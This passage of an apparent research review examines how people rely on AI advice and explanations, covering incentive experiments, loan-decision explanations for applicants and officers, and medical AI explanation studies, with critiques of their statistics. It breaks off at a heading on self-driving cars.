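The rewards in these experiments were at most a few dollars, so larger sums might have a stronger effect. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, randomly offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for avoiding common errors of reasoning. The larger bonus was more than most of the students had to live on for a month.

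The students did not use AI, but some of their problems were similar to interpreting an AI's output. One problem described a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, a woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8% chance of having it, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. People usually guess far too high. A loan officer who reads an AI's default warning could likewise overestimate the chance of default if few borrowers default.

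The $130 bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems. Accuracy improved significantly in only one of six tasks, by about 0.2 standard deviations. That task was a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Even with the high bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results, and these forecasters expected an average improvement of 25% when the bonus rose from standard to high.

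More effort helps people who know how to solve a problem but have been hasty much more than it helps people who are approaching the problem in the wrong way. In one of the tasks where performance did not improve significantly, students checked a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by turning over cards, and had to think through what each hidden side might show. Chan's employment-gap problem requires similar reasoning about cases. Higher pay alone might therefore not have corrected the participants' bids, although a short guide did.

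### Later tests with AI advice

More recent experiments have paid people for accuracy while giving them advice from an AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose an AI model that almost always got these details wrong. In the versions with money at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept their money if they declined to answer.

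One experiment had 843 participants and included reminders of the stakes before every question. Participants who could consult the AI asked for its advice 4.5 times out of six when money was at stake and 5.3 times when it was not. Their share of correct answers was 16% with money at stake and 11% without, and they declined to answer 8% of the time with money at stake and 2% without. People without access to the AI declined 41% of the time when money was at stake. Although the stakes made people more cautious, those with AI still lost about 6 cents per question on average under the payment rule, when they would have lost nothing by declining.

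Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions to make the AI fail, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to everyday use. In ordinary lending, following a good AI may be sensible. The comparison between paid and unpaid participants is more informative because both groups received equally bad advice. The money only partly protected the paid group from it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve human raters' work or reduce their overreliance. Without AI assistance, they were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one. With assistance, they were slightly less accurate when offered the bonus, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

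A bonus for every correct answer pays people as much for accepting a correct AI suggestion as for finding the answer themselves. Holstein and colleagues therefore tried paying people for working independently. They divided 180 participants equally between three pay schemes and gave them five minutes to identify distorted images, each shown with an AI suggestion and the AI's confidence level.

| Pay scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Accuracy |
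|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 51% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 3p, plus 3p for solving it independently | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 3p, plus 6p for solving it independently | 20% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but some of this reduction was only apparent. With a bonus on every image, participants often chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. They did this 45% of the time, compared with 17% under standard pay. The targeted bonus increased their reported cognitive load, and they completed fewer images.

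The gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus is less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report a highly significant *t*-value of 5.04 for a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a *t*-value of about 0.5 (0.09 × √30), which is far from significant. The weights they gave to participants who completed more images may have inflated the *t*-value. The fall in reliance was large enough to remain significant in an ordinary test.

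None of these three studies used loans or professional users. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment with real loan officers by a researcher at Arizona State University. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The intervention targeted how the officers approached the recommendations rather than how much money they stood to gain.

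## Loan explanations for applicants and for people who assess applications

A loan officer uses an AI's explanation to check a recommendation, while a refused applicant uses it to find out what she could change. Researchers have tested loan explanations for both purposes, mostly on members of the public playing one of these roles. Counterfactual explanations did well in some of these tests and badly in others.

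### Eight applications and six kinds of help

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by eleven facts. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

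- Example-based explanations showed the three most similar past applications and what the AI predicted for them.
- Feature-based explanations were bar charts made with SHAP.
- Rule-based explanations gave an "if-then" rule behind the prediction, with figures for how reliable and how widely applicable it was.
- Counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the application that the AI would have decided the other way.

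Cau and Spano call the task high-stakes because participants earned £0.12 for each correct decision. Each participant therefore had less than £1 at stake in total, and no applicant gained or lost anything. Participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average, so the results apply more to beginners than to loan officers. A decision counted as correct if it matched the recorded outcome of the application, though that outcome may have been unwise.

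The researchers measured accuracy, reliance (how often participants agreed with the AI) and cognitive load (how difficult they rated each application, from 1 to 7).

### Confident predictions and easy decisions

The AI's confidence strongly affected whether participants agreed with it. They agreed with 84% of high-confidence predictions and 61% of low-confidence ones, based on averages of the paper's figures for individual applications. They also rated the high-confidence cases about 0.4 points easier.

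But Cau and Spano had chosen applications on which the AI was right in three of the four low-confidence cases and only two of the four high-confidence ones. The lower load in the high-confidence cases was therefore not a sign of better decisions. People probably found these cases easier because the AI's high confidence gave them a reason to stop checking.

Participants with AI help made the correct decision 52% of the time, but would have been correct 62.5% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI. They accepted 77% of its wrong predictions and 69% of its correct ones. The study used only eight applications, so a few misleading ones could have produced this pattern.

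### How a disliked explanation can help

Feature-based explanations did not produce the most accurate decisions, although Cau and Spano had expected them to. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement (*p* = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.01), and no two groups differed significantly.

The evidence for counterfactuals comes from a later analysis that separated the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87 (*p* = 0.0015), with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right (*p* = 0.013). In this kind of model, the 0.87 normally describes the effect when the AI was wrong, so the effect when it was right would be 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, or almost nothing. On this reading, counterfactuals helped people reject the AI's mistakes. A coefficient of 0.87 would, for example, raise a 20% chance of catching a mistake to about 37%.

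Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, because the effect on reliance was more positive when the AI was right. But this difference would also appear if people rejected more wrong predictions and followed correct ones as often as before. The result for cognitive load is similarly ambiguous. The effect of counterfactuals on difficulty was 0.48 points lower when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Counterfactuals may have made cases easier when the AI was right, as Cau and Spano believe, or made people think harder when it was wrong.

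Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than bar charts. This is compatible with counterfactuals making decisions easier, because participants rated the two things separately. They rated the difficulty of the decision after every application, and rated the explanation once, at the end.

Suppose the AI recommends refusing Dana, the invented applicant who scored 102 points when she needed 110. A bar chart of 34, 64 and 4 points is easy to read, but it doesn't show how close she came. Counterfactuals would show the loan officer that Dana would have qualified with two years in her job, an income of $42,000 or a credit score of 720. Comparing three altered applications with the original takes effort, but the officer can then ask whether 16 more months in the same job would make Dana a safer borrower. If the officer doubts it, she has a reason to overrule the AI.

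People may also overrate explanations that look simple. Cau and Spano cite one study in which people overestimated how well they understood feature-based explanations, and another in which explanations that seemed easy were also more misleading. The layout of the counterfactuals is probably not why they helped, since the example-based explanations looked almost the same and had no measurable effect.

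Feature-based explanations did better in a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which combined part of the loan data with data from a hiring task. The paper's coefficients imply that when the AI was right but not confident, people decided correctly about 59% of the time with feature-based explanations, compared with 49% with rules or general descriptions of the AI. However, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy when the AI is right.

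Cases where the AI is wrong are a better test of whether an explanation helps people think. In 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and unsure, feature-based explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who dislike effortful thinking and to increase it among people who enjoy it (*p* = 0.041). These numbers are hard to trust because the text gives a fall from 28% to 11% in the first group, while the coefficients imply a fall from about 81% to 62% in the hiring task. This evidence is too weak to justify a bank choosing explanations for its staff by personality.

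### What applicants prefer after approval and refusal

Ramon and colleagues studied the applicant's side with conjoint analysis, a method from marketing. Researchers offer people pairs of products that differ in several features at once. They then work out how much each feature matters from people's choices, instead of asking directly.

Here, the products were explanations, which differed in format, in whether they listed three or six factors, and in how specific those factors were. The format was either a counterfactual or one of two kinds of ranking. A one-sided ranking lists the factors that contributed most to the decision, and a two-sided ranking also includes factors that counted against it.

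The analysis gives each feature a score, called a part-worth. If the part-worths of two explanations add up to *U*₁ and *U*₂, the probability that someone chooses the first is

*P* = e^*U*₁ / (e^*U*₁ + e^*U*₂).

For an approved laptop loan, the counterfactual had a part-worth of −0.917 and the two-sided ranking had one of 0.873. If the two explanations were otherwise alike, an average person would choose the counterfactual over the ranking with a probability of about 14% (1 / (1 + e^1.79)). The table applies the same calculation to every decision in the two studies. In the first study, 216 people were asked about both advertisements and refused loans. In the second, 960 people were split among the decisions in the other four rows.

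| Decision explained | Would choose the counterfactual over a one-sided ranking | Would choose the counterfactual over a two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 23% | 47% |
| Refused loan (first study) | 54% | 56% |
| Approved laptop loan | 28% | 14% |
| Approved mortgage | 20% | 17% |
| Refused laptop loan | 45% | 43% |
| Refused mortgage | 51% | 51% |

People clearly preferred rankings when the bank had approved the loan, but no format was significantly more popular after a refusal.

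Whether the loan was approved or refused affected the percentages much more than the stakes did. Refusing the loan instead of approving it raised them by 17 to 34 points, while switching between a laptop loan of $900 to $2,500 and a mortgage of $100,000 to $180,000 changed them by no more than eight points. Ramon and colleagues randomly assigned people to these four situations, so their results are better evidence about stakes than a comparison between a loan and a film suggestion.

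Stakes may have affected how much detail people wanted after a refusal. The part-worths imply that 64% would choose six factors over three for a refused mortgage, compared with 52% for a refused laptop loan. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference. Among approved applicants, the share was about two thirds for either loan.

Each question described a customer and asked participants which explanation they would prefer in that person's place. The researchers assumed that participants' own preferences would influence their answers, but someone imagining a stranger's mortgage may be less sensitive to its size than the borrower is.

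### Telling applicants what to do

A counterfactual gives an applicant a target but doesn't show how to reach it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) attributes this distinction to Karimi and colleagues, who argued that good advice also requires knowing what causes what. Dana, for example, would have got the loan with an income of $42,000. But if she takes a new job at that salary, her time in the job goes back to zero and her score becomes 42 + 64 + 0 = 106, so the bank would refuse her again. She would do better to stay in her current job for another 16 months.

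A directive explanation is one that recommends an action. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) treat finding the right advice as a planning problem. A computer looks for actions that would take the applicant from their present situation to one that the AI would approve. Each action has a cost and may fail.

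The researchers wrote the explanations for their experiment by hand. They asked 54 people to play a loan officer telling customers about decisions, and to rank three explanations in each of 15 cases. For a customer with too much debt, for example, the plain counterfactual gave the level of debt that would have changed the decision. A generic directive added that he should find ways to reduce his debt, and a specific one told him to pay off his car loan.

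Participants ranked the specific directive first 49% of the time, the generic one 26% and the plain counterfactual 25%. They ranked the plain counterfactual last 52% of the time. Singh and colleagues had added background information to the plain counterfactual so that all three explanations were about equally long, so length probably doesn't explain the result.

As in the conjoint studies, whether the loan was approved seemed to matter. Three of the four cases where the plain counterfactual did best were approvals, and all four where it did worst were refusals. Some participants liked it after an approval because it showed customers how far they were from losing the loan.

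The remaining case where it did well was a refusal. Evan earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000, and the directives suggested getting a promotion, a different job or a second one. Many participants found this condescending. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. Singh and colleagues note that financial advice websites make very similar suggestions, so people may object more to hearing the advice from the bank that just refused them than to the advice itself.

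Advice also has to suit the applicant. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people first revealed which changes they would find easier to make, and later chose between counterfactuals for refused loans. Thirty-one of them chose the version fitted to their priorities at least 70% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random, only two or three would probably have done so. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that counterfactuals that don't match the user's needs may be worse than feature-based explanations.

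Researchers have often relied on intuition to decide whether an explanation is actionable. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, therefore developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure actionability. A bank could use it to test its refusal letters on applicants before sending them out.

### Explaining what would not have helped

An applicant can also benefit from a semi-factual explanation, which describes a change that would have left the outcome the same, usually in a sentence with "even if". The bank could tell Dana that it would have refused her even if she had asked for only $5,000, which is true because its rule ignores the size of the loan. This would save her from applying again for less, but it wouldn't tell her why the bank refused her.

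Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, developed a method that adds a reason to the explanation. It gradually changes one factor, such as the size of the loan, and tracks how much each factor contributes to the AI's prediction. As the changing factor loses influence, another often gains influence and keeps the outcome the same. The method names this second factor as the reason. Dana's bank might add "because you have held your job for only eight months".

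To test the method, 15 people each compared the short and the fuller version in 32 loan cases and chose the one more useful to the customer. They chose the fuller version 69% of the time for approvals and 80% for refusals.

The fuller version repeated the short one and added a clause, so participants who chose it had only a few more words to read. The result suggests that people want a reason, but it doesn't show that they prefer semi-factuals to counterfactuals or directives, because participants weren't offered those. Aryal and Keane's tests were highly significant, but 480 choices from 15 people are much weaker evidence than 480 choices from 480 people.

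The fuller version sometimes gave reasons that a customer couldn't act on. One customer, a woman named Cora, had asked for $14,318, and the bank told her that it would have refused even $1,397 "because your Age is 57". She can't change her age, but the explanation would give her grounds to challenge the decision. Participants weren't asked whether they considered a reason useful because a customer could act on it, because a customer could challenge it, or simply because it was given.

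### Why counterfactuals succeed in some studies and fail in others

In Ahn and Alikhani's survey, people who imagined being refused a loan ranked the counterfactual explanation in their top two. The other results look inconsistent with this, but the studies used different tasks and different comparisons.

| Study | Participant's role | Form of the counterfactual | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
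| Ahn and Alikhani | Refused applicant | One sentence about having a job above a certain income | A list of facts, and comparisons with other customers or the applicant's past | One of the two favourites |
| Ramon and colleagues | Someone choosing for a refused customer | Three or six factors | Rankings of factors | No significant difference |
| Singh and colleagues | Officer informing a customer | A target value with background information | The same target with advice | Most often ranked last |
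| Cau and Spano | Officer deciding on an application | Three altered applications | Similar applications, bar charts and rules | Harder to understand than bar charts, but may have helped people catch errors |

Counterfactuals did poorly in Singh and colleagues' experiment largely because of the alternatives on offer. Both directives contained the counterfactual and added advice to it, so people who preferred them were not rejecting counterfactuals. The survey offered no explanation with advice. If it had, the counterfactual might have ranked lower there too.

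Wording probably explains much of the difference between the survey and the conjoint studies. The survey's counterfactual named a single goal, a job with an income above $40,000. A counterfactual with six factors, unlike a ranking of six factors, lists six things that would have had to be different, which may discourage an applicant more than it helps her.

The effect of the outcome has the best support, because Ramon and colleagues varied the outcome while keeping the explanation formats the same. This effect explains why counterfactuals are unpopular after approvals. It doesn't explain why, after refusals, counterfactuals did better than other formats in the survey but only about as well in the conjoint studies.

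The effect of the participant's role is the least certain, because none of these studies gave the same explanations to both applicants and assessors. The low ratings in Cau and Spano's experiment could be due to the tables of altered applications rather than the assessor's point of view.

There is still good reason to expect applicants and assessors to need different counterfactuals. An applicant needs one that she can act on or that gives her grounds to object, while an assessor needs one that could expose a mistake, even if nobody can act on it. Suppose the bank's AI would have approved Dana if she had been ten years younger. A system that leaves out unchangeable factors to give applicants better advice would hide this from the loan officer, who most needs to see it, even if a bonus for repaid loans gives her a reason not to look.

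## Doctors and medical students using explained AI diagnoses

Like loan officers, doctors who use AI judge recommendations that mainly affect someone else. But most people in the loan experiments were only playing the role of loan officer, while doctors have trained for years to make diagnoses. This training should make medical information easier for them to process than it was for the public in Ahn and Alikhani's survey, and might also help them notice a faulty explanation. Many of the medical experiments recruited students, who have only part of a doctor's knowledge.

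### Adding detail to breast cancer diagnoses

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 American clinicians classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. About 60% were radiologists, 18% were oncologists and the rest did other work in breast cancer care. They all went through five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

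1. No AI
2. The AI's diagnosis
3. The diagnosis, with a probability for each of the three options
4. The same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
5. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked as well

The AI was 81% accurate. For every image, participants rated how much they trusted the AI and how much they agreed with it, and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed. After each stage with AI, they rated how mentally demanding the task was and how stressed they felt, each with one question on a five-point scale.

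Adding detail to the diagnosis did not significantly change ratings of mental demand. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they were 0.04 points lower with probabilities, 0.18 lower with the tumour marked and 0.11 lower with the confidence areas. Stress ratings were higher in all three cases, but only the 0.39-point increase with the tumour marked was significant (*p* = 0.015).

The researchers think interpreting the marked tumour took more effort. If so, stress should have stayed high at the last stage, where the mark was still on the screen, but it fell to 0.21 points above its level with the diagnosis alone. With so few people, the peak may be due to chance. Practice and tiredness could also have affected the ratings, because everyone saw the stages in the same order.

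The researchers analysed diagnostic accuracy by the AI's confidence, not by the amount of explanation, so the study doesn't show whether more detail improved diagnoses. When the AI gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. Higher probabilities did not significantly increase trust (*p* = 0.17), although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase.

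The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but the figures behind this claim probably contain an error. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (*p* = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (*p* = 0.675). It would be strange for only the much smaller drop to be significant, because the two estimates are about equally precise in the paper's other three analyses of confidence. They would be here too if the *p*-values were swapped. The significant drop would then be on the images where the AI was unsure, perhaps because they were harder. If the two drops were swapped instead, the evidence for overreliance would be stronger than reported.

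### Effort, accuracy and speed among prospective physicians

Explanation types differed much more in Herm's earlier study. After excluding careless answers, Herm analysed responses from 246 medical students, who each judged whether six chest X-rays showed COVID-19. One X-ray had no explanation, and the other five each had a different type. The students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
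|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the AI works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual ("how-to") | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the AI did not give another answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Which parts of the image mattered ("why") | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

The students needed the least effort for the two explanation types that led to the most correct answers. Counterfactual explanations were among the most demanding, and participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment also found them hard to understand.

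However, low effort and quick answers could also mean that students accepted what the AI highlighted without checking it. The AI was about 96% accurate on test images, so following it would usually give the right answer. Herm suspected some overreliance and left it to later researchers to test whether students could detect wrong advice. The "why" explanation also came first on Herm's efficiency score, which combined effort, accuracy and time, but a student who copied an accurate AI without thinking would also do very well on that score.

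Herm recommends eye tracking as a follow-up. It might show whether students who found the "why" explanation easy had looked at the whole lung or only at the highlighted part.

### How explanations changed 257 students' choices

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student made decisions on 15 cases, for a total of 3,855. The paper calls these decisions diagnoses, but students were choosing the best of five medicines for a patient.

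For each case, students first divided 100 percentage points among the medicines by how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a large language model (an AI that produces text), and could change their answer. Half the students also saw an explanation of the advice. In one case, about a 68-year-old man with high blood fats after a heart attack, the explanation compared his blood results with the recommended levels and gave reasons for choosing one drug first and possibly adding another.

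Students earned more for putting more weight on the right medicine. More accurate choices also increased a donation to patients with a severe nerve disease, so the students' decisions affected real patients. The amounts were small, averaging about $15 per student and $268 for all the patients together. Khanna and colleagues did not vary these stakes.

Accuracy here means the average probability that students put on the right medicine after seeing the advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) when the AI was right, but lowered it by 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%) when the AI was wrong.

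The wrong advice alone caused most of the damage. The table separates students whose first choice was right from those whose first choice was wrong.

| First choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
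| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

After wrong advice with no explanation, students who had started with the right medicine left only about 36% on it. Adding an explanation led them to give up much of that 36%.

Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while people treat fluency as a sign that the answer is right. Explanations raised students' confidence in both situations, measured by how much they concentrated their points on one medicine. But Khanna and colleagues assumed that the explanations were equally good in both and did not have anyone rate them.

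They also tested whether expressing uncertainty helped, by giving some students two options with probabilities instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But the standard errors of the two losses are over 2 points each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation were also more accurate after wrong advice (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%).

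### The net effect at different error rates

Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is its error rate, the net effect in percentage points is

6.3 × (1 − *e*) − 4.9 × *e* = 6.3 − 11.2*e*.

GPT-4o was wrong in about 27% of cases, so the net effect was 6.3 − 11.2 × 0.27, or about 3.3 points. The effect would reach zero if it were wrong in about 56% of cases.

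The estimate differs between versions of the paper. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft about the same 3,855 decisions, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The table shows the net effect with both sets of figures.

| AI's error rate | Net effect with +6.3 and −4.9 | Net effect with +4.3 and −4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| 20% | +4.1 | +2.5 |
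| 27% | +3.3 | +1.9 |
| 40% | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −1.0 |

This table isn't a reliable guide to an individual hospital's results, because the calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the error rate changes. A more accurate AI may make its remaining mistakes on unusual patients, whom doctors also find difficult. Doctors may also check its diagnoses less often.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose the AI tends to be wrong about the sickest patients, so that each mistake does three times as much harm. The net effect becomes 6.3 × (1 − *e*) − 14.7 × *e*, which is only about 0.6 points at an error rate of 27% and is negative at rates above 30%. The stakes for the patient therefore affect whether an explanation is worth showing, even if they don't affect how the doctor reads it.

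The effect of explanations also varied with whether a student's first choice of medicine was right. The paper's figures imply that first choices were right in about 60% of cases where the AI was right, but only about 30% where it was wrong. After allowing for this, explanations helped students by about 8 points when they started with the wrong medicine and hurt them by about 2 points when they started with the right one. Explanations therefore offer less benefit and more risk to a doctor who is usually right without help.

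### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Earlier evidence suggests that the form of an explanation also affects how easily it misleads people. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's findings on chest X-rays. All had learned to read such images, but they were not specialist radiologists. Each person saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

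Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

Participants nevertheless ranked text explanations best on average and heat maps worst. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same AI model made the predictions in every version. Participants spent an average of 43 seconds per case with text and 36 without an explanation, but the extra time did not protect them from wrong advice.

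Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained, which can differ from whether the AI's finding is correct. For example, a text might accurately describe a shadow in the left lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. When the finding was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. An inaccurate explanation of a wrong finding could help by giving readers a reason to doubt the AI. Combining text with a heat map worked best when explanations were accurate for correct findings and inaccurate for wrong ones.

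In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists became more accurate as the AI explained more when its prediction was right, but explanations could also convince them of a wrong prediction. The AI was wrong in half of the test cases, much more often than it normally would be. The radiologists saw one flat slice of each lung instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which may have kept them from using some of their expertise.

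An explanation may not help even when it exposes a fault in the AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The AI's explanations showed that it was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians' accuracy did not recover. This kind of mistake is harder to notice than a path through a wall in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, because a doctor who sees a highlighted bone must also ask why the AI used it.

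### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A 2026 experiment with experienced specialists had a more encouraging result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model:

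- A standard answer gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning.
- A differential diagnosis listed five possible diseases, with a short justification for each.
- A step-by-step explanation set out the reasons for a single diagnosis.

Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, 9.7 points more than those given the list and 7.2 points more than those given the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step explanation helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

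Other figures in the paper support this explanation less. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often whether it came with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) or as a standard answer (30.6%). The list did worst, with 80% following its top suggestion, perhaps because a doctor who sees five named diseases stops thinking about others.

The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% for the standard answer. That difference is one case out of 20, and it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. But this left less data, so there could still be a real but smaller benefit.

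### Expertise and cognitive load

The breast cancer study gives some evidence that experience reduces load. Older clinicians reported less mental demand and stress than younger ones, and years of experience were also related to mental demand. The *p*-values are extremely small, but they imply about 100 independent observations, and the study had only 28 people. The researchers seem to have treated each person's ratings from the four AI stages as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more certain.

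Even a real difference would show only that older clinicians found the whole task easier. To find out whether expertise makes explanations less demanding, researchers would have to compare how much load an explanation adds for specialists and for beginners.

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight epilepsy physicians about ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness. In interviews, some physicians wanted more information and others feared overload. The physicians also suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail, which fits the expertise reversal effect, although the study didn't test it.

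These physicians rated three kinds of explanation. One named two symptoms that supported the AI's diagnosis, one was a counterfactual and one gave reasons for ruling out other diseases. They found the list of symptoms the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But Liedeker and colleagues had replaced any symptom in that list that medical experts didn't consider relevant, even if it had influenced the AI more than its replacement did. This made the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the AI's reasons. A physician who saw the original symptom might have noticed that the AI was using the wrong evidence.

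Most of the physicians would not have used any of the three explanations to explain a case to a colleague. They said they knew too little about how reliable the AI was and disliked seeing the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. Their own explanations often ruled out other diseases, but they gave low ratings to the AI explanations that did this. They may therefore have objected to the AI's particular reasons rather than to this style of explanation.

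### Expertise and wrong explanations

The clearest contrast between experts and lay people comes from a 2026 study of skin disease with nearly 800 participants, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Lay people tended to trust a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Primary care doctors resisted wrong advice and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Columbia DBMI more cautiously says that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

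However, the two groups had different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to suggest possible diseases without a list to choose from. If someone doubts her own answer to a yes-or-no question, the only alternative is the AI's. An open question allows other answers, so the tasks may explain part of the difference between the groups.

The doctors' result also seems to conflict with the finding that radiologists did best with detailed reasoning. The radiologists' AI gave better diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, which could have hidden any harm from the explanation itself. Radiologists also work with scans all the time, while skin disease is only part of a primary care doctor's job, so a primary care doctor may be close to a beginner at diagnosing it.

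More knowledge gave medical students limited protection against wrong AI diagnoses. Khanna and colleagues grouped students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers, and called those with above-average accuracy "experts", although none had finished medical school. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the accuracy of the less confident "experts" by 12.4 percentage points, from 22.4% to 10.0%. Less accurate students lost 3 to 4 points.

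Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations harm competent people most, but a direct test of this was not statistically significant. The less accurate students had only about 9% to 11% on the right medicine before any explanation, so they could not have lost 12 points. The explanation removed much of the better students' advantage when the advice was wrong, but they still ended up slightly ahead.

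Beginners may not benefit even from correct explanations. In a randomized trial with 111 students early in their training, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. If correct explanations truly brought no gain, explanations would do harm on average however rarely the AI was wrong. But the trial could have been too small to detect a modest gain, and the less accurate students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment improved a great deal when the AI was right.

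Orson Xu, the skin study's lead author, plausibly suggests that doctors resist because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. Zewe reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

But all the students in Khanna and colleagues' study recorded their own answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one. Answering first may not stop students from switching if they don't know why their answer is better than the AI's. To separate the effects of knowledge and timing, researchers could give students and specialists the same cases and explanations, and show half of each group the explanation only after they make a diagnosis.

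## Explanations from self-driving cars in dangerous situations

Driving is a good setting for testing how ordinary people react to faulty explanations, because almost anyone watching the road can see whether a car has braked for a pedestrian or a cyclist. By contrast, noticing that an AI's explanation of a scan is wrong requires medical knowledge.

A passenger in a fully self-driving car has no driving decisions to make, so an explanation can only inform or calm her. In a partly automated car, the driver may have to act within seconds, and a badly designed explanation could cause an accident.

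### Correct driving with a wrong explanation

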